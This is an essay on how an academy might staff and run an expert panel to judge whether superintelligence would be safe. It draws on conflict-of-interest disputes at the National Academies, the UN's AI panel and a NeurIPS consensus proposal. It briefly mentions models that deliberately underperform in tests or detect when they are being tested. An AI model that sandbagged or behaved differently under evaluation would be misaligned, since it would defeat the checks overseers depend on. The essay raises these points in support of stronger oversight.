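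The National Academies (2017) replied that all the members had complied with a "stringent, well-defined, and transparent" policy, and called it "unfair and disingenuous" for critics to substitute their own idea of a conflict for that policy. The reply is partly persuasive because Krimsky and Schwab looked back three years and set no minimum value for investments, whereas the policy counted only current interests and ignored holdings below $10,000. One of their six cases rested on company support that a member had acknowledged in a 2012 article. Krimsky and Schwab's article also disclosed that Schwab worked for the advocacy group Food & Water Watch.

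But the stricter criteria do not explain most of the result. According to Krimsky and Schwab, five of the six had patents or company funding while they were on the committee, ties that seem to count as current under the National Academies' own definition. The reply did not dispute any particular tie. Neither side showed whether the ties had affected the report's conclusions.

The drug-waste case is worse. Companies sold some expensive drugs in vials that held more than many patients needed, and Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, paid for what doctors threw away. Congress asked for a study of the problem, which cost $1.2 million. In 2021 the committee advised the government to stop tracking the waste and not to try to recover the money.

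*At Least Half of Panel Advising Congress on Drug Policy* (2021), an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that at least seven of the panel's 14 members had past or current ties to drug companies that the panel's report left out. The panel's report had disclosed unavoidable conflicts for two others, bringing the total to at least nine members, or 64%. One of the seven was working as an expert witness for Merck, at $875 an hour, while serving on the panel. *National Academies' Report Took Pharma-Friendly Stance After Millions in Gifts From Drugmakers*, an investigation by the health news service KHN, reported that another had stood to receive about $1.4 million when a larger company bought the drug maker on whose board they sat.

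The National Academies told KHN that the two members KHN had asked about had "no current conflicts of interest" during the study. William Kearney, a spokesman for the National Academies, told POGO that the committee had an appropriate balance of expertise and perspectives. He did not explain why the report had left out so many of the committee members' connections.

Some of the ties had also ended only recently. One member told POGO that their paid work for AstraZeneca had ended ten days before the National Academies first asked about their interest in serving. The member added that an ongoing relationship should have been disqualifying.

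Congress did not take the advice, and in August 2021 the Senate passed an infrastructure bill that required drug companies to pay refunds. The Congressional Budget Office had disagreed with the committee's economics and expected billions of dollars in savings, so the conflicts may not have been why Congress rejected the advice. But they gave critics an easy way to dismiss the report without discussing its argument.

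Institutions can have conflicts of interest too. KHN found that drug makers had given the National Academies at least $10 million since 2015, but none of it paid for this study. POGO also lists Google among the corporate donors. A superintelligence report should disclose any money the academy receives from AI developers and from foundations that fund the developers' critics. This would fit the National Academy of Sciences' *NAS Council Policy Statement on Objectivity, Independence, and Excellence* (2024), which sets a goal of disclosing funding sources and relevant relationships.

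### The reforms of 2017 and 2021

The National Academies changed their rules twice soon after this sort of criticism. In 2017 they began to print disclosures of conflicts in the reports themselves, instead of only online, and held their staff to the same rules as committee members, according to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. The Chronicle of Higher Education described the review as a response to complaints about the crops report and an earlier one on pain relief, where nine of the 19 authors had ties to makers of narcotic painkillers. Kearney said that the criticism had "nothing to do with" the review, according to BioEdge.

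The 2021 reform went further, requiring committee members from 7 September that year to disclose relevant relationships from the previous five years. But it still disqualified people only for current conflicts, and it raised the value below which assets didn't count from $10,000 to $15,000. POGO pointed out that someone could hold just under that amount in each of any number of companies. A panel member could therefore hold almost $75,000 of shares across five frontier developers without having a conflict under the policy.

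The present rules would have caught part of the drug-waste problem. Current paid work as an expert witness for an affected company now counts as a conflict, and Merck had received at least $92.7 million from Medicare for discarded medicine between 2017 and 2019. The member whose consulting had ended ten days earlier could still serve, but readers would know about the consulting. In the crops case, a company grant could still not count as a conflict if the National Academies accepted it as an unrestricted merit award.

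POGO proposed 11 stricter rules, including removing the $15,000 floor and the exception for merit grants. Any relevant relationship in the previous ten years would disqualify a candidate, unless the National Academies publicly justified an exception. This might be workable for drug policy, but for alignment it would exclude Geoffrey Hinton, Scott Aaronson, and most other people who have seen how a frontier developer works and then left. The academy would need to make so many exceptions that the rule would have little effect.

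### Balance between people who build AI and people who want it stopped

A committee can be free of financial conflicts and still be unbalanced, so the law requires balance separately. The National Academies expect members to have points of view and try to balance them, and any member can publish a dissent. Under the 2003 policy, nobody serves as the representative of an interest group. Bias disqualifies someone only in extreme cases, such as when they are totally committed to one view and unwilling to consider evidence against it.

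Conflict-of-interest rules and balance can work against each other, as they did on a National Academies committee on the use of monkeys and other primates in government-funded research. In *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria*, the Animal Welfare Institute objected that ten of the 13 provisional members had used animals in research. Only three had expertise in alternatives to animal testing, and two of them used animals as well. The National Academies flagged two of the experts in alternatives for a possible conflict because they were involved with companies that produce such methods, but flagged none of the members whose careers depended on primate research.

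The Institute campaigns for animals, and its count does not measure what the ten members thought, since a scientist who has worked with monkeys may be keen to replace them. Still, the pattern is a natural result of rules that cover money from companies. A professor whose laboratory would close without primates can have just as much at stake as someone with company funding, but their salary comes from a university and their grants are usually merit awards, so they may have no conflict to report.

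On a superintelligence panel, the same rules would probably tilt membership the other way. People who build frontier AI have salaries and shares that count as financial conflicts. People who want to stop frontier AI development mostly work for nonprofits and universities, so they would have to disclose their views but would not be disqualified. An academy that applied only the conflict rules, however carefully, could end up with a panel of critics. Developers would then complain, with some justification, that the academy had treated only one kind of bias as a problem.

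Balancing the panel with equal numbers from each camp would imply that the evidence is evenly divided before anyone had looked at it, and would reward whichever camp defined itself more narrowly. Allocating seats in proportion to researchers' opinions would be no easier, because the proportions would depend on whether the academy counted machine-learning researchers in general or alignment specialists. The camps also overlap, since pioneers such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Statement.

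It would be better to balance the panel on the particular disputes it has to settle, such as whether results from weaker models will hold for a superintelligence and whether people can reliably oversee systems more capable than they are. The panel should have at least one capable person on each side of each dispute. Employees of two different developers might disagree about the first, and a developer's employee might agree with a campaigner about the second.

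The academy should also ask every candidate, before appointment, what evidence would change their mind. A developer's scientist who cannot describe any result that would justify stopping is unsuitable, and so is a campaigner who cannot describe any that would justify going ahead. This test does not rule out people who signed the Statement, because someone can support a ban that lasts until scientists agree superintelligence is safe and still judge fairly whether they have agreed.

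Public comment can help to correct an unbalanced membership list. Krimsky and Schwab note that the National Academies added a molecular biologist and two members with expertise in sociology to the crops committee after public comments and two resignations. Comments on a superintelligence panel would come from very well-organised groups, so the academy would have to judge objections on their merits rather than their number.

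### What strict screening would cost

The main argument against strict screening is that it removes the best-informed people. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of academies, says in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* (January 2026) that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts, and that those positions may bring insights a panel badly needs. It therefore rejects rigid standards and decides case by case. IAFNS, a research body with links to the food industry, similarly warns that ever stricter policies could keep the most experienced scientists off expert panels. This warning is plausible, but the food industry would also benefit if academies believed it.

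Strict screening would not leave the academy short of people. By the counts given earlier, about 520 people work on technical AI safety outside frontier developers. Even if contracts, shares or other ties ruled out half of them, 260 would remain for eight specialist seats, though many of those would be too junior or too busy.

A panel that excluded developers' staff would lose specific knowledge. Only a developer's staff know which safety tests the company ran and did not publish, how often a training run went wrong, and which safeguards people switched off because they slowed the work down. The panel could demand some of this in writing, but it would have to know what to ask for. Government testers at UK AISI may be the best substitutes, since they examine advanced models without owning a share of the company. Their availability makes it harder to claim that a conflict of interest is unavoidable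 when the panel needs expertise in model evaluation. That claim is more credible when the panel needs experience of training the newest models, which very few people outside the developers have.

The second *International AI Safety Report* shows that a competent panel can do a lot without current company staff. But that panel was summarising published research, and did not have to decide whether one developer's unpublished evidence was good enough.

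Loose screening would do the most damage if the panel approved a system. Opponents would look up every member's shares, and if most members had ties to developers, they could make the same argument that critics made about drug waste. A rejection would be harder to attack this way, because members with shares would have voted against their own interests, but developers would examine the other members' grants and signatures. A wrong approval could also be much harder to reverse than a wrong rejection. The academy therefore has good reason to screen more strictly for interests that favour approval, provided it says so beforehand and balances the panel to offset the resulting tilt.

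### Partial fixes

Selling shares is the cleanest remedy, and a stock market listing would make it easier. Selling removes one financial incentive completely, but a current employee would still have a salary, colleagues and probably more shares to come. US law lets many federal officials defer tax on investments they sell to avoid a conflict. Academy volunteers can't, so a candidate might have to pay a lot of tax to take an unpaid job, and some of the best would refuse.

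Recusal, in which a member stays out of decisions that affect their own interests, suits this panel badly, though it works for an oversight board that deals with many separate subjects. If the panel is judging one developer's plan, an employee of that developer would have to sit out nearly all of the panel's work. An employee of a rival could take part, but would then be judging a competitor and perhaps reading its trade secrets, which the 2003 policy treated as a source of unfair advantage. If the question is whether superintelligence in general would be safe, every developer has an interest in the whole answer, so recusing its employees from part of the work would not remove the conflict.

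Recently departed staff are more promising. They know roughly what current employees know and no longer draw a salary from the company. Their knowledge goes out of date, perhaps within a year or two, so the academy would have to recruit them soon after they leave. They are not a neutral sample, because some resign in protest and others move to a competitor. Many will also have signed confidentiality agreements. POGO would exclude anyone who cannot disclose a relevant relationship. A superintelligence panel would also have to get the developer to release former employees from any agreement that stopped them from describing safety problems, and a refusal would itself be useful information for the panel.

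Future jobs are a bigger worry than past ones. The 2003 policy counted a pending job application as a current interest but not the possibility of applying later. That possibility matters when a developer could offer a panellist several times their present salary. KHN reported that a former transplant surgeon resigned from a National Academies committee on organ transplants in 2021 after taking a consulting job that appeared to create a conflict. The resignation came only after The Washington Post had asked about the job. Members of a superintelligence panel should agree not to accept work, grants or shares from a developer during the study or for perhaps two years afterwards. The academy would have to pay them for this, because otherwise it would mostly attract people who never wanted such a job or already had enough money.

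The academy could appoint experts with conflicts of interest whom it cannot replace, but limit their number. On a committee of 12, it might allow two, from different developers, and bar both from chairing the committee or drafting its conclusions. It could take evidence from other company staff without giving them a vote. Two members could not form a majority, but their influence could still be far out of proportion to their number if they were the only members who had trained a frontier model. The academy should appoint them only if it can also find a former employee or a government tester who knows enough to contradict them.

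## Choosing what role the outsiders get

An outside expert can pass every check for bias and still have little influence on the report if the academy only asks them to testify. Their influence depends mostly on whether they help write the draft and whether the academy needs their signature. The National Academies' *Contribute Expertise* page invites prospective volunteers to serve on committees, speak at events or review reports. An academy could also hire outsiders as consultants, make one of them a co-chair, or host a panel made up entirely of outsiders.

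### From witness to separate panel

The table lists these roles in order of the power they give to outsiders.

| Role of outsiders | Who drafts | Who votes | Who signs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | Committee | Committee | Committee and academy | Committee asks the wrong questions or misreads the answers |
| Reviewer | Committee | Committee | Committee and academy | Criticism comes after the committee has made up its mind |
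| Consultant | Consultant drafts analyses, committee drafts conclusions | Committee | Committee and academy | Committee signs work it cannot check |
| Minority of the committee | Whole committee | All members | All members and academy | Colleagues overrule the specialists, or defer to them too much |
| Majority of the committee | Whole committee, mostly outsiders | All members | All members and academy | Elected members cannot tell when the specialists are wrong |
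| Co-chair | Committee, under both chairs | All members | All members and academy | Chairs disagree and the draft stalls |
| Separate panel that the academy hosts | Panel | Panel | Panel only | Nobody commits the academy to the answer |

"Votes" is a loose term here, because the National Academies' study committees try to reach agreement. The National Academy of Engineering says that all committee members and the appropriate academy officials sign off on a report before its release. In practice, a member votes by signing, refusing to sign or publishing a dissent.

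Complete agreement is unlikely on a large panel, even when the evidence is good. If each of 15 members independently had a 5% chance of refusing to sign, the chance that all would sign would be 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. The academy should therefore decide before the study begins whether it would publish an approval with one or two dissents. If it decided after learning who the dissenters were, people would suspect it of choosing the rule to get the answer it wanted.

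Testifying is the easiest role to offer and takes a busy researcher only a day or two. But witnesses leave before the committee deliberates in private, so they cannot correct misunderstandings in the draft. Misreading was a common cause of disagreement even among the alignment researchers Baig and colleagues studied, and it would presumably be more common among chemists.

Secrecy is also a problem. The National Academy of Engineering says that, with few exceptions, committees gather information in public meetings and keep outsiders' written evidence in a public file. That rule is good for most subjects, but on this panel it could discourage a developer from handing over unpublished test results, and some evidence, such as a working method for getting round a safeguard, would be dangerous to publish. The academy could make an exception, but then outside critics could not check the evidence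 that mattered most.

Reviewers at least see a draft. The committee must answer their comments in detail but does not have to agree with them, and independent monitors check the answers. The academy publishes the reviewers' names but keeps their comments confidential. A reviewer could therefore tell the committee that approving a system was a serious mistake, and readers would see only that this person had reviewed the report.

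Unlike witnesses and reviewers, consultants can produce new evidence. An academy might pay an independent laboratory to repeat a developer's tests or spend a month attacking its safeguards. But the consultant decides which tests to run and how to interpret them, and a committee without specialists would have to take the results on trust. Hiring consultants is useful, but it doesn't replace having specialists on the committee.

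Specialists who are full members can see every draft and object to it. If they are a small minority, their colleagues may outvote them on points that only the specialists understand. Colleagues might also defer too much to the only member who has trained a frontier model. The National Academies warn of a similar problem in their policy for oversight boards, where members may show "too much deference" to a colleague whose employer sponsors the work.

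A majority of outsiders is normal at the National Academies. Even for oversight boards, the policy calls only for "consideration" of the importance of including elected members and sets no minimum. A majority of alignment specialists, many of them young and without academic posts, would be new. If they shared a mistaken assumption, the elected members might not notice it.

A co-chair signs the report like every other member but has much more control over which witnesses the committee hears and who writes the first draft. One sensible arrangement is to pair an elected academy member who has run difficult committees with an alignment specialist who can tell whether a technical chapter is right. This works only if the two can settle disputes, because co-chairs from rival camps could easily leave the panel with two drafts.

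A hosted panel gives outsiders the most freedom. They write and sign the text, while the academy organises the work and its review. But the text would not be the academy's own judgment, so it may be of limited use to a government that wants that.

### Two National Academies rosters

The National Academies' 2025 study of machine learning in safety-critical systems shows how much power outsiders can already have. According to the National Academies, only two of the ten people who completed it, George Pappas and Jonathan How, were elected members of a US academy. An eleventh, Werner Damm, a German safety engineer and member of his country's academy of science and engineering, resigned from the study in July 2024.

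Two of the ten committee members worked for companies, Robert Griffin for IBM and Ashley Llorens for Microsoft. According to their National Academies biographies, Griffin's highest degree is a bachelor's and Llorens's is a master's, so the lack of a PhD need not keep an alignment researcher off a committee. Thomas Dietterich, whose biography describes him as one of the pioneers of machine learning, was not an elected academy member. Open Philanthropy, which also funds alignment research, paid for the study, but no committee member's biography gives alignment as their main subject.

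The second case is smaller and more recent. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) is a rapid expert consultation that the National Academies released on 24 June 2026. Of its three authors, only Paul England is an elected member. He had recently retired from Microsoft Research. Giovanni Vigna, a professor in Santa Barbara, also leads a group at the technology company Broadcom.

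Five outside advisers, including Peter Weinberger of Google and Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist, supplemented the authors' expertise. Five other people reviewed the draft. The consultation used outsiders as authors, advisers and reviewers, but only the authors had the final say.

The next table compares the two rosters with the expertise a superintelligence panel would need. It is based on short biographies, so it may miss knowledge that members had but did not list.

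| Competence | Machine-learning committee, 2025 | Cybersecurity authors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and evaluating frontier models | Partly: strong in machine learning, but not mainly in frontier models | No |
| Interpretability | No | No |
| Oversight of more capable systems | No | No |
| Alignment theory | No | No |
| Security | Partly: one member spent ten years at the National Security Agency | Yes, all three |
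| Safety engineering | Yes, several members | Partly: England worked on hardware that recovers from attacks |
| Statistics and forecasting | Partly: decisions under uncertainty | No |
| Misuse and societal resilience | No | Partly: cyberattacks, but not biology |

Both groups suited the questions they had to answer. The machine-learning committee could have judged whether a self-driving car was ready for the road, and the three security specialists could have looked for ways to steal a model. But a panel combining all 13 people would include nobody whose main work is interpretability, scalable oversight or alignment theory.

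Advisers filled one gap in the cybersecurity roster. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) cites Song's research on testing how well AI agents exploit software flaws. It also cites a paper on models that deliberately underperform in tests and another on interpretability for alignment. Those two are the only ones of its about 45 references that are mainly about alignment problems, which is reasonable for a document on cybersecurity.

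### Who stands behind the text

The two documents also differ in who is responsible for them. The machine-learning report is a consensus study report, so it represents the National Academies' own position. In the cybersecurity consultation, the National Academies say that responsibility "rests entirely with the individual authors". The National Academies ran the consultation's review and editing, and their staff helped with research and writing.

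Readers may easily miss this. The National Academies announced the findings as coming from "a new rapid expert consultation from the National Academies". The format also excludes policy recommendations, but the authors come fairly close to making one when they conclude that organisations must adopt AI for cyber defence: "Acting responsibly, but acting, is the only viable path." If three authors ended a consultation on superintelligence with a similar sentence, a developer would probably quote it as the academies' approval.

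A rapid consultation is also supposed to cover a narrow topic with a body of evidence behind it. Whether a superintelligence would be safe is a very broad question with little evidence behind it. But the format would suit smaller parts of the question, such as whether a particular test is still valid when the model can detect that it is being tested. An academy could commission several rapid consultations from outside specialists and give the results to a study committee as evidence. The specialists would be responsible for the technical findings, and the committee and the academy for the verdict.

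### Panels built without an academy

Other organisations have brought alignment specialists and senior scientists together without using an academy. The table gives the composition of three of them. The shares are approximate because people often have more than one employer.

| Body | Size | How people joined | From companies | From nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Chair and 33 writers, plus advisers | Chair leads the writing team; governments nominate an advisory panel | 0 of 33 writers | 12 of 33 (36%) |
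| Singapore Consensus 2026 | 94 listed contributors, plus a 14-person steering committee and the writers | Through a scientific meeting that Singapore organised | 22 of 94 (23%) | About a third |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 members | Open call; Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | At least 7 of 40 (18%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |

The *International AI Safety Report* gets its standing from its chair, Yoshua Bengio, while two lead writers, three chapter leads and 28 other writers, most of them specialists, draft the text. The writing team has full discretion over the content. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of an advisory panel, but according to the report, the panel gives only technical feedback.

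The academies had an even smaller role. The Royal Society and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences were among the outside reviewers who commented on the report, which the specialists wrote. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also reviewed it, which let developers correct mistakes without giving them a vote.

An academy could copy most of this, but not the way the report handles responsibility. The chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the text, yet according to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the writers or the governments. This is acceptable for a summary of research, but it would be strange in a document that allowed a company to build superintelligence, because nobody would have clearly said they thought the system was safe.

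*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a two-day meeting in May 2026. Its 94 named contributors come from developers, governments, universities and nonprofits, and all took part as individuals. Five of them work for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The steering committee includes Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, but also the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

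This mixture works because the participants only had to agree on what to study. A developer and a campaigner can both want better tests, even if they expect opposite results. It would be much harder for them to agree on a verdict. The Future of Life Institute had seven people on the Consensus's lists. That many would be hard to defend in a body that decides whether the condition in the Institute's own Statement has been met.

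The United Nations set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to produce yearly assessments of the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires members to help with drafting and reviewing, so a famous scientist cannot join in name only. It also allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation.

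More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered the open call, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat. Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. The members elected Bengio and the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

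The panel is wide-ranging but has few alignment specialists. Of the short biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, only Maximilian Nickel's mentions alignment research, and Nickel works for Meta. Bengio also works on alignment, though his biography does not say so. The two American members study computational linguistics and AI for scientific discovery. A limit of two people per country makes sense for a global body, but it is very restrictive in a field concentrated around San Francisco and London.

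An open call has not protected the UN's AI panel from criticism. The Inquirer reported that a US official objected to "the nontransparent way" it was chosen. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, pointed out that four members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) also reported links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

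The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has been quick, however. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each round of assessments, by Oweke's account, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. An academy panel on superintelligence would not need that step, and six or seven years would be too long in a field where new models appear every few months. But the UN panel spent its four months on a preliminary survey of existing research, and checking a developer's unpublished experiments would probably take longer.

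### Should a machine-learning conference do it instead?

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed giving the job of finding consensus to a much larger group, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about it. Laboratories produce evidence and the *International AI Safety Report* summarises it, but Bommasani knew of no established body that formed a consensus.

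Much of Bommasani's argument is that a consensus process, to be legitimate, must involve scientists and be easy for them to join. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and those who could not get a visa could take part through the website the conference already uses for peer review. No academy panel could involve so many researchers. A consensus that scientists themselves found convincing would be more credible to governments.

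The proposal starts with small trials. NeurIPS could set up a year-round working group, invite papers on where researchers agree, and hold debates with surveys before and after the conference. Bommasani also borrows from the UN's climate panel, whose authors seek agreement through discussion instead of voting, use fixed terms for degrees of likelihood, and describe rival interpretations when they cannot agree.

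One objection to Bommasani's proposal is that NeurIPS is a scientific conference and should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that peer review already helps to form scientific consensus, that the conference already accepts papers on policy, and that it could keep to questions that depend on technical expertise. This is persuasive for the proposal's examples, such as deciding which evaluations to trust and how to set the thresholds at which rules apply to a model. It is less persuasive for superintelligence, where a technical finding would determine whether a ban stays in place.

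The other objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani points out that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before they reached a consensus, and that researchers who disagree can often agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. They can, but the Statement's condition requires more than agreement on which experiments to run. AI researchers also can't measure superintelligence the way climate scientists measured the climate, because it doesn't exist yet.

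Bommasani concedes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, and that critics of the climate panel have argued its search for consensus favours expected outcomes and can play down extreme ones. This matters more here than either objection, because the extreme outcome is the main question for a superintelligence panel. If the process moved disagreements about extreme risks into a footnote, it could produce a broad consensus that left out the risks people were worried about.

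Industry influence is another difficulty. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for funding, and that industry is well represented among its attendees and leaders. The suggested remedy is recusal, similar to the conference's rules for reviewing papers, but it would work no better here than on an academy panel.

Field's survey suggests that many NeurIPS authors know little about alignment, so a vote of 16,000 attendees could be inclusive, but its outcome could still depend on people who had never studied the problem.

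NeurIPS could be very useful in a more limited role. The Statement requires *broad* scientific consensus, which 15 panellists cannot measure by themselves. The conference could survey researchers, report alignment specialists' answers separately, and repeat the survey after the panel published its evidence. The academy's panel would judge whether the developer's case was sound, and NeurIPS would measure how many researchers agreed. If the panel's judgement and the survey results conflicted, the Statement's consensus condition would not be met.

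### A sample roster

The best form for the panel is probably a consensus study committee on which outsiders are full members and hold a narrow majority. The 15-seat roster below includes two people for each kind of work that requires recent AI research experience, and uses elected members wherever the academies have plenty of candidates.

| Competence | Seats | Elected members could fill | Where to find the others |
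|---|---|---|---|
| Chairing the panel | 1 | 1 | – |
| Training and evaluating frontier models | 2 | 0 | Former developer staff, government testers |
| Interpretability | 2 | 0 | Universities, nonprofits |
| Oversight of more capable systems | 2 | 0 | Nonprofits, government institutes |
| Alignment theory | 1 | 1 | – |
| Security | 2 | 1 | People who attack AI systems for a living |
| Safety engineering | 2 | 2 | – |
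| Statistics and forecasting | 2 | 1 | Forecasters with a scored record |
| Misuse and societal resilience | 1 | 1 | – |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 8 outsiders |

Elected members would hold seven seats, or 47%, compared with 20% on the 2025 machine-learning committee. They could hold more, but only by taking places from people with more relevant experience. The alignment-theory seat could go to a mathematician or theoretical computer scientist, and working theorists could appear as witnesses. A member of the medical academy with experience of public-health emergencies could take the resilience seat. If the charge covered misuse in full, the panel would need at least one more seat.

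The chair should be an elected member without ties to a developer or a campaign, mainly because senior scientists are more likely to know how to run a divided committee. One of the eight outsiders could serve as vice-chair and take charge of the technical drafts. This would give the specialists much of a co-chair's influence while leaving one person to settle disputes over procedure.

Having two specialists per subject also makes the panel more likely to notice a flaw. If each interpretability researcher has a 70% chance of spotting a serious error in the developer's evidence, there is a 91% chance that at least one of two working independently will spot it (1 − 0.3²). The gain would be much smaller if both had trained in the same team and learned to trust the same methods. The academy should therefore choose pairs from different research groups, and preferably pair someone who has built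 a technique with someone who has shown where it fails.

The roster leaves out current employees of frontier developers, though their companies could review the draft for factual errors, as they did for the *International AI Safety Report*. If the academy decided it needed a current employee, that person should take one of the two training seats.

The two seats for oversight of more capable systems are the weakest. The academies have no obvious candidates for them, and many of the people with practical experience work for the developers. The other AI seats have similar problems, but interpretability researchers can practise on open models, and security specialists can attack existing systems. Oversight researchers can test whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, or whether AI help lets people catch mistakes they would otherwise miss. But nobody has supervised a system far more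 capable than every human at nearly everything, so even the best candidate would have to extrapolate from work on weaker systems.

An academy could partly compensate by hiring a laboratory to attack the developer's oversight scheme, with both oversight specialists choosing the tests. If the specialists still disagreed about whether the scheme would work on a superintelligence, the other 13 members would have no good way to decide who was right, and the panel should not approve the system.

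## What co-opting outsiders does to an academy's authority

Giving eight of 15 panel seats to outsiders could strengthen an academy's authority as a source of expertise but weaken its authority as an institution. The panel would probably give a better answer about superintelligence than the academy's own members would, but people might find that answer harder to accept because they had asked an academy and most of the panel would not belong to it.

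### Being right and being accepted

Reliability here means how likely a panel is to be right. Standing means how widely people accept the academy as the body entitled to answer, even if they dislike its answer. A football referee has standing even when a television replay shows the call was wrong, and a viewer who has seen the replay can't change the score.

Bommasani's proposal for NeurIPS to lead scientific consensus mostly concerns whether that consensus is legitimate and credible. A process could meet all of the proposal's conditions and still reach a false conclusion.

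A change in membership can raise an academy's reliability while lowering its standing, or the reverse. A chemist with a Nobel Prize would add to a superintelligence panel's standing but probably do little for its reliability. A 28-year-old without a degree who had found serious flaws in several safety reports would make the panel more reliable but not more prestigious. The National Academy of Sciences faced a similar choice in 1967, when it was setting up a Board on Medicine to advise on health policy. The doctors who drew up the list of candidates knew very little about current social scientists. According to *Creating the Institute of Medicine*, a National Academies Press history of the period, somebody suggested the sociologist Daniel Bell because he was well known. Bell declined, citing "a lack of competence" on medical questions.

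Suppose, purely for illustration, that a panel of academy members has a 70% chance of being right, and that the government has an 80% chance of following it. Replacing half the members with specialists raises the first figure to 85% but lowers the second to 60%. If the government is equally likely to follow right and wrong verdicts, the possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Members only | Mixed panel |
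|---|---|---|
| Government follows a correct verdict | 56% | 51% |
| Government follows a wrong verdict | 24% | 9% |
| Government ignores the panel | 20% | 40% |

The mixed panel gives up five percentage points of good influence and removes 15 points of bad influence. Standing is valuable when a panel is right, but it makes a wrong verdict more dangerous. The mixed panel is still not clearly better, because a government that ignores it might ask a worse panel or let the developer go ahead.

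### Authority from eminence

On the traditional view, an academy's authority comes from the eminence of the people it elects. The argument against bringing in outsiders then goes like this:

1. People defer to an academy because its members have proved to be exceptional scientists.
2. They defer to a report because scientists of that kind wrote it.
3. Outside experts have not passed the same test.
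4. Therefore, the more outsiders write the report, the less authority it has.

Leaders of the National Academy of Sciences reasoned this way in 1941, when a Yale professor urged the academy to admit more distinguished doctors. They replied that a medical section would attract people who were "merely clinicians", and the academy dropped the idea for 27 years.

But exceptional work in physics does not qualify anyone to judge a medical treatment or an AI system. According to National Academies Press, Philip Handler, a biochemist who became the academy's president in 1969, told its council that members' qualifications did not match the practical expertise the academy needed to advise on policy. He also feared that a separate academy of medicine would take over much of the advisory work and erode the academy's prestige. He could have been right on both points, since an academy can have prestige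 even if its advice is unreliable.

The academy had first confronted its lack of expertise in 1916, during the First World War. Its roughly 150 members could not keep up with requests for advice on military preparedness, according to the National Academies. The astrophysicist George Ellery Hale persuaded it to set up a National Research Council with people from the government, the armed forces, universities and private laboratories. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Organization of the National Research Council* describes the academy as having been "relatively inert" for decades. The council proved useful enough in the war for President Woodrow Wilson to make it permanent in 1918. It later became the principal operating agency of both the science and engineering academies, according to the American Institute of Physics' *National Research Council*. The outsiders therefore seem to have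 raised the academy's standing by making it more active.

The parallel with AI is weak because Hale's recruits and the government both wanted to win the war. Nobody asked the recruits from private laboratories to judge whether their employers' most valuable product was safe.

The National Academy of Engineering, founded in 1964, is a closer parallel because it brought in people from companies. Engineers had complained that the scientists did not respect their profession. Once the engineers had their own academy, officers of the science academy thought it elected people better known as executives of large firms than as scientists. In 1969 the science academy's leaders decided that the engineers' success should "not be followed as a precedent". But these complaints came from inside the institution, and the engineering academy survived them. It also had decades to earn respect on many subjects,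 whereas a superintelligence panel might have only one report in which to earn it.

In July 1969 the leaders of the National Academy of Sciences rejected a proposed National Academy of Medicine, partly because it would have "variable criteria" for membership. The compromise was the Institute of Medicine, founded in 1970, which could have members from many professions but could not call itself an academy. It did not become the National Academy of Medicine until 2015. According to *A History of the National Academy of Medicine* (Berkowitz, Schultz and DeStefano, 2023), a quarter of the Institute's members had to come from outside medicine and the biomedical sciences. The book also quotes a 2011 New York Times article that ranked the Institute among "the nation's most esteemed and authoritative advisors" on health. Although this is an official history, the newspaper's praise is decent evidence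 that a mixed membership did not ruin the Institute's standing.

A defender of eminence could reply that the doctors benefited from the science academy's prestige. They agreed to work with it partly because of its reputation, and foundations soon gave their board money. The science academy also kept its own elections, so it never tested how admitting hundreds of doctors and executives would affect its prestige. These cases suggest that an academy can get advice from outsiders without losing its standing, provided it keeps the honour of membership separate from the job of advising, but they don't show that eminence is unimportant. Appointing alignment researchers to a study committee would keep membership and advising separate.

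### Authority from procedure

If readers care more about how an academy produces a report than about who belongs to the academy, outsiders should matter even less:

1. Few readers can check a technical report, so they judge it by how the academy selected the committee, reviewed the draft and disclosed the members' interests.
2. An academy can apply the same rules to outsiders as to its own members.
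3. Therefore, bringing in outsiders changes the report's authority very little.

The National Academies already work roughly this way, since outsiders often hold most of the seats on their committees. But people can receive reports from the same institution very differently. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner compared three of the academy's reports on diet and health: one was very influential, one was largely discredited, and the academy cancelled the third before publication. One of the three was a proposed revision of the Recommended Daily Allowances, the official guide to how much of each nutrient people need, according to Stanford University Press's description of Hilgartner's book, *Science on Stage*. The discredited report, from 1980, found no reason for healthy Americans to eat less cholesterol, and critics seized on some members' ties to the food industry.

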